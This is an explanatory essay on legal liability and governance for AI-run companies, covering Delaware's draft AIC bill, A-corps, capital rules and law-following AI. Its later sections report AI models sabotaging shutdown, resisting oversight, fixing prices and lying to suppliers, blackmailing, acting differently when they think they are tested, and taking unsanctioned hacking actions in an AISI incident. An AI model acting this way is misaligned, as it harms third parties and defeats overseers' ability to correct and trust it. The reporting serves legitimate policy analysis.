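Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna choosing the stock, setting the prices and hiring the staff. Quinn (2026) describes it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage on its own. If a company owns such a shop, an unpaid supplier can sue the company, which has a name, an address and a bank account. The supplier doesn't need the law to treat the AI agent as a person.

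In several proposals, the company would be the legal person and the AI agent would only manage it. The agent would need no rights of its own, and a claimant would still have a defendant with some money.

A company's assets belong to the company, not its owner, so the company's creditors have first claim on them, ahead of the owner's personal creditors. Limited liability prevents the company's creditors from taking the owner's personal property, such as her house.

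Suppose the baker puts 5,000 dollars into a new company and lets her AI agent buy flour only in that company's name. If the agent orders 50,000 dollars of flour, the seller can claim against the company, which has only 5,000 dollars, but not against the bakery. This is close to the Roman slave's fund, except that the owner of a modern company generally can't empty it to avoid paying its debts.

A careful seller would look at the new company's finances first and ask for payment in advance or the baker's personal guarantee. The rival supplier, whom the AI agent slandered, had no chance to take these precautions, and neither would a tenant injured in a fire. Limited liability is therefore much harder to justify when the people owed money are victims of accidents and other wrongs than when they chose to do business with the company.

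### What company law already allows

Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be natural persons. The rules for a limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form popular with small businesses, leave most of its management to a private contract called the operating agreement. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that this flexibility already lets software control a company, in three steps:

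1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the legal term for an LLC's owner.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She withdraws, and the company carries on with no members.

The program would control a legal person that has rights, while still having none itself. The third step is the doubtful one, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thought that an operating agreement could override this rule in some states, and that two LLCs could also own each other. Matthew Scherer replied that courts were unlikely to accept a company with nobody behind it.

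The argument is much less controversial if the human stays on as owner. Even so, Delaware officials have given mixed signals. According to GovTech, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said an AI agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies but probably couldn't start an LLC, because state rules assume various "human touches". She later co-wrote an article that cites a 2023 essay in *Science*, which found nothing in several states' laws that clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company without a human. The two positions are compatible because forming a company is different from running one.

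In 2018 the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted most of Bayern's argument, but he expected companies with no human controller to do best in crime, where it helps that they can't be imprisoned. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they wouldn't notice that a program had taken over. A state that tried to ban such companies would lose them, and their fees, to a more permissive state.

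Wyoming in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022 went further than Bayern's reading of the general law by passing statutes for decentralised autonomous organisations. These organisations run partly on programs stored on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Members typically vote using digital tokens, and the programs carry out the result. The programs mostly follow fixed rules, so the statutes deal more with automatic voting and payment than with software that decides what to do. Tennessee's legislature has since passed a ban on AI personhood, which is consistent with its earlier statute because the legal person in such an organisation is the company.

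According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, President Milei's "non-human corporation" would need no human shareholder, owner or director. A claimant could sue such a company, but if it had no money, there would be no human owner to pursue. The main American proposals, by contrast, keep an owner.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans own and AI agents run. The owners must disclose their ownership, which many states don't require of an LLC's owners. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

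To decide whether an ordinary company has done something, a court asks which human did it and what authority that human had. This works badly for AI agents, which can copy themselves, hand work to other models and disappear when the task ends. An A-corp would use cryptographic keys instead:

1. When the A-corp starts, its owner gives a secret key to an AI manager.
2. Anything the manager signs with the key is legally the A-corp's act.
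3. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AI agents, and can withdraw them.
4. A bank or seller checks the signature and the limits before it deals with any of them.

In the paper's example, an AI manager starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. One copy is allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another is allowed to spend up to $100. The bank only has to check the token, so it doesn't need to work out whether two copies are the same AI agent.

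This would settle many contract-law disputes about authority. If the AI manager gave its purchasing agent a token limited to 5,000 dollars, the flour seller's system would reject a larger order. If the token were unlimited, the A-corp would owe the full price. It couldn't argue that the agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the agent as separate from the A-corp.

Keys are less useful for torts, because an AI agent can overheat an oven without signing anything. Under the proposal, an A-corp has legally acted only if someone used its credentials, so a tenant with burns might have no company to sue. A court could relax that rule, but it would then have to ask which software controlled the oven and for whom, which is the inquiry the keys were supposed to replace. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant public activities.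 That would make an unsigned act illegal, but it wouldn't show whose act it was. Someone who stole the key, or tricked the AI manager with hidden instructions, would also produce valid signatures.

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to use the form. They also argue that making an owner pay for harm she couldn't practically have prevented deters nothing. But an owner who can't control how an AI agent behaves can still decide not to put it in charge of the ovens, and she is more likely to do so if she must pay for fires. The victim also needs the money whether or not the owner could have prevented the fire. Arbel and colleagues say legislators could expand owners' liability, or even make it unlimited, if experience showed a need.

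### Delaware's draft bill

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its decisions are unusually influential. In 2025 its legislators asked a state commission on AI to draft a law by January 2026 for testing AI agents in corporate governance, according to Delaware News. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and allow it only within a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from particular state rules.

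| Subject | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Owner | Each AIC has exactly one owner. In the trial, the owner must be a Delaware company or similar body, and it can't be another AIC. |
| Manager | An AI agent runs the business and records everything it does. If the AIC loses its AI agent, the owner runs the business and has 30 days to appoint another. |
| Purpose | An AIC may do any lawful business except banking, and must state its purpose in a public filing. |
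| Capital | The AIC needs enough capital for its business. Its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. |
| Trading partners | The AIC may test its service only on companies and other organisations, not on individuals. |
| Time limit | The owner must finish the test within 24 months of receiving a registration number. |

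Before dealing with another organisation, an AIC must disclose who owns it, its owner's registration number, when the test will end, and where to complain. It must also explain that the owner has a liability shield and that Delaware doesn't endorse the service. By going ahead, the other organisation agrees to bring any dispute before Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court. These warnings would help the flour seller, but the tenant and the rival would probably never see them.

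The draft calls the AI manager "an agent of the AIC" and counts it as a "person" in rules about the manager. The AI manager would thus have a legal agent's power to bind the company, which software lacks under the Restatement's comment on computer programs, but it could not own anything. This is an unusually clear example of a legislature granting one of Kurki's incidents of personhood without the rest.

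#### Knowledge and intent

Section 81-103 covers claims that depend on a state of mind. It presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the AI agent has stored or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI agent intended its acts and the consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. The second presumption is very close to what Ayres and Balkin proposed for AI programs generally.

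These presumptions could change the outcome of the rival's claim for injurious falsehood. The claim may fail against the baker because she didn't know that the post about the safety inspection was false. If an AIC had published the post, the rival could argue that the company's AI agent was able to look up the inspection result, so both the agent and the company are presumed to have known it. That reading of the draft may be too broad, because a model with internet access can derive an enormous number of facts. The draft doesn't explain what evidence would rebut the presumption. The presumptions also apply only to the AI agent and the AIC, so they don't show that the owner knew anything.

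#### What the owner would owe

Under section 81-303, the owner isn't liable for the AIC's debts just because it owns the AIC. American courts sometimes get around such rules by finding that a company was merely its owner's instrument, or that it was acting as the owner's legal agent. The draft rules out both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred. Even then, the owner can be liable in three situations:

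- It used the AIC for fraud or for a wilful violation of the law. "Wilful" here includes cases in which the owner merely should have known that the law prohibited such conduct.
- It let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose.
- Its own conduct made it liable under some other law, for example because it carelessly gave the AI agent control of dangerous equipment.

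The third exception, from section 81-302, may be the most useful to an injured tenant. But the more decisions the owner leaves to the AI agent, the less the owner itself does that a tenant could criticise. An owner that read a safety report and ignored it would be in a worse position than one that had asked the AI agent to handle all such reports. A post on The Innovation Attorney, a legal blog, asks whether the AIC's activity log could provide the evidence needed to overcome the liability shield. The log could do so if it showed that the owner had seen warnings, so owners have a reason not to read it.

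The owner also has a duty to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors can enforce it. This duty could undo much of the liability shield. Suppose an AIC with $500,000 loses a $10 million lawsuit. Read literally, the draft would make the owner contribute more than $9.5 million. A court would have to reconcile that with section 81-303, which protects the owner from the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise".

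The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC is "like any limited liability company" in protecting its owner, so he probably didn't intend unlimited top-ups. Legislators could easily settle this by stating whether the duty covers losses from lawsuits. If it does, what a victim can recover depends on the wealth of the owner, which may itself be an LLC with few assets. The owner must show adequate capital when it applies, but the draft doesn't clearly require it to keep that capital afterwards.

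#### Records closed to the public

An AIC's formation certificate would be public and would name its owner. Most of what the state learned from the trial would not be made public, because applications, incident reports and other records that participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share these records with other regulators, auditors and grand juries, and would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test.

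Some secrecy makes sense, because applicants have to describe their software and its weaknesses. But under the draft, someone harmed by one AIC might never learn of a similar accident at another, even though it could be important evidence for her claim. Requiring incident reports to be published with trade secrets removed would protect applicants nearly as well.

### Who supports the bill

As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, according to Quinn. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it includes a $1,000 annual tax on every AIC.

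Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the public case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, an AI company. Their main argument is that AI agents will do business anyway, and that without a legal form in the United States they will do it offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They argue that an AIC would give claimants a defendant to sue, and that legislators could learn from a supervised trial of the AIC. They also point out that officials could suspend an AIC and that criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply.

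The argument about evidence is stronger. A company that wants to avoid courts has no reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The AIC would mostly attract businesses that could already operate through an ordinary company, and it would offer them exemptions from some state rules and a clearer liability shield.

Both of these supporters, who wrote the article together, have an interest in the outcome. Stan (2026) notes in *Delaware AIC* that one is the official who would run the programme and the other founded the company building it. By their own account, Norm Ai leads the partnership developing it. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits applicants and set the minimum capital. She has said that a new type of company would benefit the state's revenues. Company taxes and fees already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue.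 LoPucki worried about this competition for fees. The supporters' interest is a good reason to have someone else set the minimum capital, though it doesn't make the bill wrong.

The bill also has critics. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The law professor Andrew Baker told the Financial Times that the shield looked too generous and that its supporters hadn't justified it well enough. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try.

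### When a precaution stops paying

Limited liability can make even an honest owner careless. Suppose an AI-run company has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a safety measure costing $40,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 a year, so the measure is worth buying from society's point of view.

An owner with full liability would buy the measure, because she would otherwise expect to lose $100,000 a year. If she owns the business through a company with $500,000 in assets, she can lose no more than that. Her expected loss falls to $5,000 a year, and the victims bear the other $95,000. The measure now costs her eight times what it saves her.

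The measure saves the owner money only if the company has more than $4 million at stake, since 1 per cent of $4 million is $40,000. A capital requirement that looks substantial could therefore have no effect on whether the owner takes the measure. Delaware's draft gives no figure for the minimum capital.

This calculation leaves out some reasons for care. A profitable company has future earnings to lose, a bad accident would hurt the owner's reputation, and she may herself be negligent if she refuses a cheap safety measure. Future earnings are a weak incentive in Delaware's trial, however, because each test ends after two years at most. The risk of being found negligent would be a stronger incentive if a human made the decision. If the AI manager turned the measure down without telling her, a claimant would have to show that she was careless in leaving such decisions to it.

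### Many companies, one model

In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank considers when limited liability for AI-run companies is compatible with proper care. He starts from the point that these companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them.

Suppose the business above has $5 million in a single company. The owner would buy the safety measure, because her expected loss without it is $50,000. She then divides the business among ten companies with $500,000 each. Each does a tenth of the work and has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the accident, so the total risk is the same. But an accident now costs her only the $500,000 in the company responsible.

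| How the owner holds the business | Most she can lose in one accident | Expected loss per year | Does the $40,000 measure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her own name | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| One company with $5 million | $5 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| One company with $500,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Ten companies with $500,000 each | $500,000 | $5,000 | No |

The ten companies together hold as much capital as the single large one, and each could meet a minimum capital requirement of $500,000. Zucca concludes that capital requirements for each company are ineffective when owners can split their capital among companies this way. He adds that the companies don't have to be tiny, because those with a few units of activity each still keep most of the liability shield.

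Arbel and colleagues expect this splitting to be rare, because each A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and running many of them would be awkward. They note that the telephone company AT&T hasn't divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T needs one network, while many AI-run businesses could consist of separate copies doing similar jobs. A New York taxi business is a closer comparison. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, the owner had split his cabs among ten companies, two cabs to each, with only the minimum insurance on each cab. The state's highest court held that this alone didn't make him personally liable to a pedestrian injured by one of the cabs.

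Delaware's draft doesn't limit how many AICs one owner may have. Every new service needs a separate application, so the committee could refuse an obvious attempt to split a business. That control would disappear if Delaware later let anyone form an AIC, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to do if the trial goes well.

Zucca's other concern is that companies with different owners may run on the same model. Two hundred such companies might each have $500,000 and a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm. If their accidents are unrelated, about two happen in an average year, and an insurer that collected $100,000 a year from each company would receive roughly what it had to pay out. If one fault in the shared model causes all the accidents, most years have none, but when the fault occurs, all 200 companies cause harm at once. The harm then totals $2 billion, and the companies have $100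 million between them.

In that case, the developer can most easily prevent the harm, since it can repair the model once for everybody. Zucca calculates that under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. He compares this to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans together and sells them to investors. The developer corresponds to the bank and the victims to the investors, but the victims never agreed to buy anything and can't price the risk.

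Regulators often make the seller in a securitisation keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. Zucca finds that a developer would need to keep nearly all the loss that the companies using its model can't pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full harm from its defects. In the example above, 5 per cent of the unpaid $1.9 billion is only $95 million. Zucca acknowledges that the 5 per cent rule has a different purpose, and uses it only to show how far current practice is from what he recommends.

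His proposal requires courts to distinguish a defect in the model from a mistake by the company using it. That is often difficult, as product liability cases show. It should be easier when many companies fail in the same way on the same day, which is also when the developer's liability matters most.

### Insurance, capital and the owner's assets

Compulsory insurance could restore the owner's incentive at a reasonable price. An insurer covering the full $10 million would charge at least $100,000 a year without the safety measure and very little with it, so the owner would save money by spending the $40,000. This works only if the insurer can check that the measure is in place, since otherwise it has to charge careful and careless owners the same. Insurers may also refuse to cover a fault in a shared model, because a single event could bankrupt them. Delaware's draft lets an AIC buy insurance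 against liability connected with owning it, but doesn't require it to buy any to compensate victims.

Higher capital requirements don't depend on an insurer's knowledge, but they are expensive. To make the safety measure worth buying, the owner of the $500,000 company would have to add $3.5 million. If she could earn 5 percentage points more by investing that money elsewhere, tying it up in the company would cost her $175,000 a year, which is more than the expected harm. At that cost, many useful small businesses would never start.

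Solvency rules have a different gap because they require only enough capital for a firm to survive nearly all years. Insurance regulators often set the standard at 99.5 per cent, meaning a firm should fail in no more than one year in 200. A firm could comply without holding any capital for a shared fault that occurs once in 300 years. Zucca therefore argues that regulators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency.

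Arbel and colleagues rely on veil piercing, which costs nothing until something goes wrong, as the main protection against A-corps with too little capital, and they want courts to use it readily. For the owner of the $500,000 company, the safety measure would be worth its cost if she saw more than about a 37 per cent chance that a court would make her cover the remaining $9.5 million. Few owners who had read *Walkovszky* would put the chance that high. Delaware's draft would reduce the chance further by removing the usual arguments for piercing once the AIC has met the capital test.

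Zucca would instead add up the liability of all companies under common control. If one of the owner's ten companies caused the accident, the victims could claim from all ten, and her expected loss would return to $50,000. This would be fairly easy to add to Delaware's draft, because every AIC has a single named owner. But the rule would also have to identify who controls that owner, because otherwise she could make a separate LLC the owner of each AIC.

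It also wouldn't help when 200 unrelated owners use one faulty model. In such cases, Zucca wants developers to be liable for harm from defects in their models and to hold enough capital to pay for it. Delaware's draft has no such rule, and a developer that only supplied the model to an AIC wouldn't have to show the committee that it had any money.

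## Can legal duties and penalties change what an AI agent does?

Capital rules, insurance and veil piercing put pressure on the people and companies behind an AI agent. Lawmakers should aim their rules at humans if only humans respond to law, but they can also aim rules at AI agents if the agents respond too. Rules for agents would help most when no human could have prevented the harm. Suppose the baker's AI agent posts its false claim about the rival supplier while the baker is asleep. Making her pay would compensate the rival, but it might not prevent the next false claim if she had no way to predict the first.

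Arbel and colleagues would deter AI agents by threatening the resources that the agents need. They draw a comparison with a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They argue that holding only Walmart liable would be perverse, because the employee can easily prevent the murders by not committing them. *Law-Following AI* relies more on training. It would place legal duties on AI agents and require companies to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when their users tell them to.

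### The threat of losing resources

Kolt's objection to punishing software was that it doesn't value money and has no savings to lose. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI agent needs money whether or not it values it. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI agent pursues goals, and changes its methods when costs and obstacles change.
2. Almost every goal takes resources, such as money, licences and computing power.
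3. The law can take resources away from the AI agent that did wrong.
4. The AI agent can foresee this, so it avoids illegal acts that would cost it more than they gain.

AI agents seem to pursue goals. During training, developers reward a model for following instructions and for solving problems with checkable answers, and the model generalises from these rewards. Arbel and colleagues compare this to training a puppy, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still do so in the bedroom. After training, the deployer's instructions and the user's request also shape what the model does. AI agents respond to some disadvantages too. For example, an agent may move its work to another computer if the hardware is slow.

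A slow computer affects the job at hand, though, while a court judgment may come two years later. The baker's AI agent has finished its job once the flour arrives, so a later fine can't interfere with its goal. The threat of a fine makes more sense for an AI agent that runs a business indefinitely.

Computing power is the best example of a resource that AI agents need, because they can't run without it. With more of it, an agent can run more copies of itself and reason for longer. Arbel and colleagues argue that this need limits even an AI that secretly copies itself to an outside server, because the copy can't run without money for computing power. Their argument is convincing if sellers check their customers, but the copy might steal computing power or pay in cryptocurrency. Some harmful goals also need hardly any resources. For example, an AI agent can publish a secret in seconds, and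 confiscating its money afterwards won't make the secret private again.

AI agents own nothing that a court could confiscate, so Arbel and colleagues propose that AI-run companies, which they call A-corps, hold the money. But an A-corp's human owner could take the money out as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the company's money on the manager's own goals, as a kind of salary. The manager would then have something to lose, but it would also have money to spend on goals that no human chose.

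### Punishing the right AI agent

A penalty deters only if it falls on whoever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. The problem is worse if each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, because Anna will confess to everything and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them.

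Copies of one AI model may share a goal or compete with each other, and they may disappear before anyone investigates. Arbel and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from others as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Courts need only thin identity to hold owners liable, but they need thick identity to deter the agent itself.

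They expect AI managers, rather than courts, to work out which copies share a goal, because a manager that shares control of the company's money with the wrong AI agent will lose the money. Suppose one copy of a model has to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy is trying to send the same traveller to Copenhagen. If the first copy controls the money, it might let the second only research taxi prices at first, and give it more power as trust grows. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money and close, so the survivors should be companies that behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

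This is an ingenious way around a hard problem, but markets select for profit, and a company that breaks the law without getting caught may be more profitable than one that obeys it. Bankruptcy also doesn't remove the model, since another owner can put it in charge of a new company.

### Would it obey?

Even if a penalty reaches the right AI agent, it deters less when the company has too little capital to pay it, as it does with a human owner. Suppose an AI manager could gain $20,000 of business by slandering a competitor, with a 10 per cent chance that a court would order its company to pay $300,000. The expected loss of $30,000 would deter a manager that cares only about money. If the company has only $50,000, the expected loss falls to $5,000, which is less than the gain from the slander.

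Arbel and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said they would never run again. This suggests that some models act to preserve their ability to continue running. But the experiment also complicates the case for deterrence, because o3 responded to the threat of shutdown by disabling the mechanism. An AI manager at a company might similarly respond to the risk of a fine by deleting the evidence.

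A more serious worry is that an AI agent might obey the law only until it is powerful enough to ignore it. AI safety researchers call this a "treacherous turn". Giving such an agent a company could increase the danger by helping it acquire money. Arbel and colleagues reply that the agent would at least hold the money where courts could see and confiscate it, and that having a lawful way to pursue its goals would give it less reason to rebel. They also expect other AI-run companies to help stop an agent that defied the law, since those companies would benefit from a stable legal order.

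These replies work only while the law can be enforced against the AI agent. If an agent can prevent confiscation, the threat no longer gives it a reason to obey. Other AI-run companies may not help either if they use the same model, because they could all stop obeying at the same time.

Good behaviour in the past doesn't settle the question, since an agent waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would behave well too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got encouraging early results from its tests for sabotage. But it warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch them.

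### Duties built in by training

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. An AI agent that obeys the law because of fines is a bad man in this sense. *Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that would benefit the principal. A competent henchman would still obey most laws, to avoid the penalties that follow from getting caught.

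The alternative is an AI agent that treats the law as a limit on what it may do, whether or not anyone is watching. It would refuse both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. If the baker told it to get cheap flour, it wouldn't slander a supplier to get a discount. It wouldn't have to believe in the law, as long as it reliably acted as if it did.

*Law-Following AI* proposes making AI agents "legal actors", meaning that the law would recognise their acts as their own and impose duties on them without giving them any rights. Infants, by contrast, have rights but few duties. The paper acknowledges that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which it rejects as a model. It argues that the capacity to understand and follow rules is enough to justify a duty. For example, if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could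 retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Placing legal duties on software would help victims even though software can't pay damages, because an employer is vicariously liable for a worker only if the worker has committed a wrong. If software owes no duties, it can't commit a wrong, so a court has no basis for applying the same rule to it. If software had a duty not to slander, the rival supplier could argue that the deployer or the baker was vicariously liable for the software's slander. Courts would still have to decide how to treat wrongs that require intent.

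The plan also depends on models understanding the law. Current models can read statutes and cases directly, whereas earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 got a B at best on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Understanding the law is probably no longer the main obstacle for common legal questions, but a model that understands the law may not follow it.

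### Who would enforce the duty

The AI agent would owe the duty, but humans and companies would face most of the consequences if it didn't comply. *Law-Following AI* considers rules for people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents, and several ways to enforce them.

| Measure | How it could work |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Deploying or using an AI henchman would automatically count as careless. |
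| Wider damages | Victims could recover purely financial losses if the AI agent acted unlawfully. |
| Fines | The government could fine a company for an AI agent's violation even if nobody was harmed. |
| Testing before use | An AI agent would need a minimum score on a test of obedience to law. |
| Cancelling contracts | A person could get out of a bad deal that an AI henchman had induced her to make. |
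| Technical barriers | Government AI agents could refuse to deal with uncertified ones, and chips could refuse to run them. |

Wider damages would help the rival most, because it has lost sales and American negligence law usually doesn't compensate for lost sales alone. Fines would be more useful where many people each lose too little to sue.

The paper makes its firmest case for testing AI agents before governments use them. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, but a human official may still refuse an illegal order because they fear prison or think the order is wrong. An AI henchman would have neither reason to refuse. The paper leaves open how much testing to require of private companies, because strict licensing could hold back innovation and personal freedom. It suggests that developers could at least disclose which laws they tell their AI agents to follow and how reliably the agents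 do so.

However, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that the approach may reward the appearance of lawful behaviour over the substance. An AI agent could pass every test, then break the law when nobody is checking. This is the treacherous turn again, so training shares the main weakness of penalties. Its advantage over penalties is that a well-trained agent would also obey laws it could profitably break.

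### When the law is unclear

Lawyers often disagree about what the law requires. An AI agent that relied on its own legal judgment might reach strange conclusions and act on them. *Law-Following AI* suggests it would be better for the agent to predict what a court would decide. But the agent would have to ignore possibilities such as hiding the evidence, bribing the judge or persuading the president to pardon it. Some rules for government also rarely come before a court, so the agent would have few rulings on which to base a prediction.

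The baker's login to the wholesale site shows how difficult this could be. Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Amazon and Perplexity, the login is probably not a computer crime if the agent runs on her own computer, but it still breaks the site's terms. *Law-Following AI* gives priority to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, so an agent designed that way might log in anyway. The wholesaler would then have to rely on a breach of contract claim.

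Perfect obedience to the law may not be desirable. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators may have written some rules without expecting anyone to enforce them fully, and millions of obedient AI agents would suddenly make those rules strict. An agent that asked a lawyer about every doubtful case would be slow and expensive. *Law-Following AI* therefore leaves room for AI agents to take some legal risks, but it doesn't specify how many.

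AI agents that obey the law would also give judges more power. If one trial judge reinterpreted a statute, every AI agent in the country might change its behaviour the same day. The paper suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Some acts are legal because no human could do them on a harmful scale. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of large numbers of AI agents learning to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Each agent might comply with rules written for human traders while the market became less fair. Neither training nor fines would help until legislators changed the rules.

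### What AI agents do under pressure

Several experiments have tested whether AI agents follow rules that get in the way of a task. In December 2025 Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues published a benchmark of 40 tasks, each with a performance target that the agent could reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. The 12 models they tested broke the rules in 1.3 to 71.4 per cent of runs, with nine of them between 30 and 50 per cent. The models often classified the same behaviour as wrong when asked to evaluate it separately.

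The large gap between the best and worst models suggests that a developer's choices strongly affect how well an agent follows rules, which is encouraging for the proposal in *Law-Following AI*. The benchmark is less informative about fines, because the agents faced no penalty for breaking a rule.

An older experiment comes closer to testing deterrence. In 2023 Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had GPT-4 play a stock trader who receives an illegal insider tip. The model used the tip less often when the researchers made getting caught more likely and the profit smaller, but it didn't stop completely. This is some evidence for Arbel and colleagues' argument, although the trader, the profit and the risk existed only in a prompt, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which readers can change the legal payoffs and see how models respond,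 but they report no results from it in their article.

Businesses run by AI provide more realistic evidence. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts. Newer models did much better in a second phase, but they still made legal mistakes. They were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 statute bans trading in onion futures. A model also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

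These mistakes look more like failures to spot the relevant law than deliberate choices to risk a penalty. A fine can't deter an AI agent that doesn't recognise that a law applies, but a simple legal check before each contract might have caught both mistakes. The model also dropped the onion deal once it learned of the ban, without any threat.

Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, found more deliberate misconduct in a simulation in early 2026. The company told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise the balance of a vending machine business. The model fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, but the simulation had no regulator to punish it. The model also sometimes seemed to realise that the business wasn't real.

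Andon Market, the San Francisco shop managed by the AI agent Luna, would be a better place to study penalties, because it has real customers and staff. A fine would leave less money for stock and wages. But one shop would provide little evidence about deterrence in general, and its human owners could change Luna's instructions after a fine, which would make it hard to tell whether the software or the humans had responded.

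### The AISI incident

In July 2026 AI agents went further than their testers intended during a routine assessment of their hacking skills. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled (*Incident Report*, 2026). On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reports that the tests covered seven models and that the most serious case involved an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project.

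AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and varied the information available to the model. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on AI agents understanding the law, because the model could recognise the harm and still cause it. Developers would have to test what an agent does during a task, not just what it says about the task. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, possibly because they were better trained. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe a situation is real. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 used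 blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

AISI told the model about a victim but didn't threaten it with a penalty. The model had no budget to lose and no business to protect, and its task rewarded breaking into computers. Its behaviour shows that knowing about a victim isn't always enough to stop a model, but not that fines would fail.

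A direct test would give AI agents a business to run over a long period and a budget they needed to keep it going. Researchers would vary the size of fines and the chance of getting caught, and compare agents with and without training to follow the law. They would also have to check whether agents that seemed to break fewer rules were obeying the law or hiding their violations better.

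## What would an identifier for an AI agent contain, and what would it prove?

Before anyone can sue over what an AI agent did, or get it switched off, they need to know whose agent it was. In February 2026, an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, and he couldn't find out whose it was. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change meant to make the code run faster. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in any new contribution.

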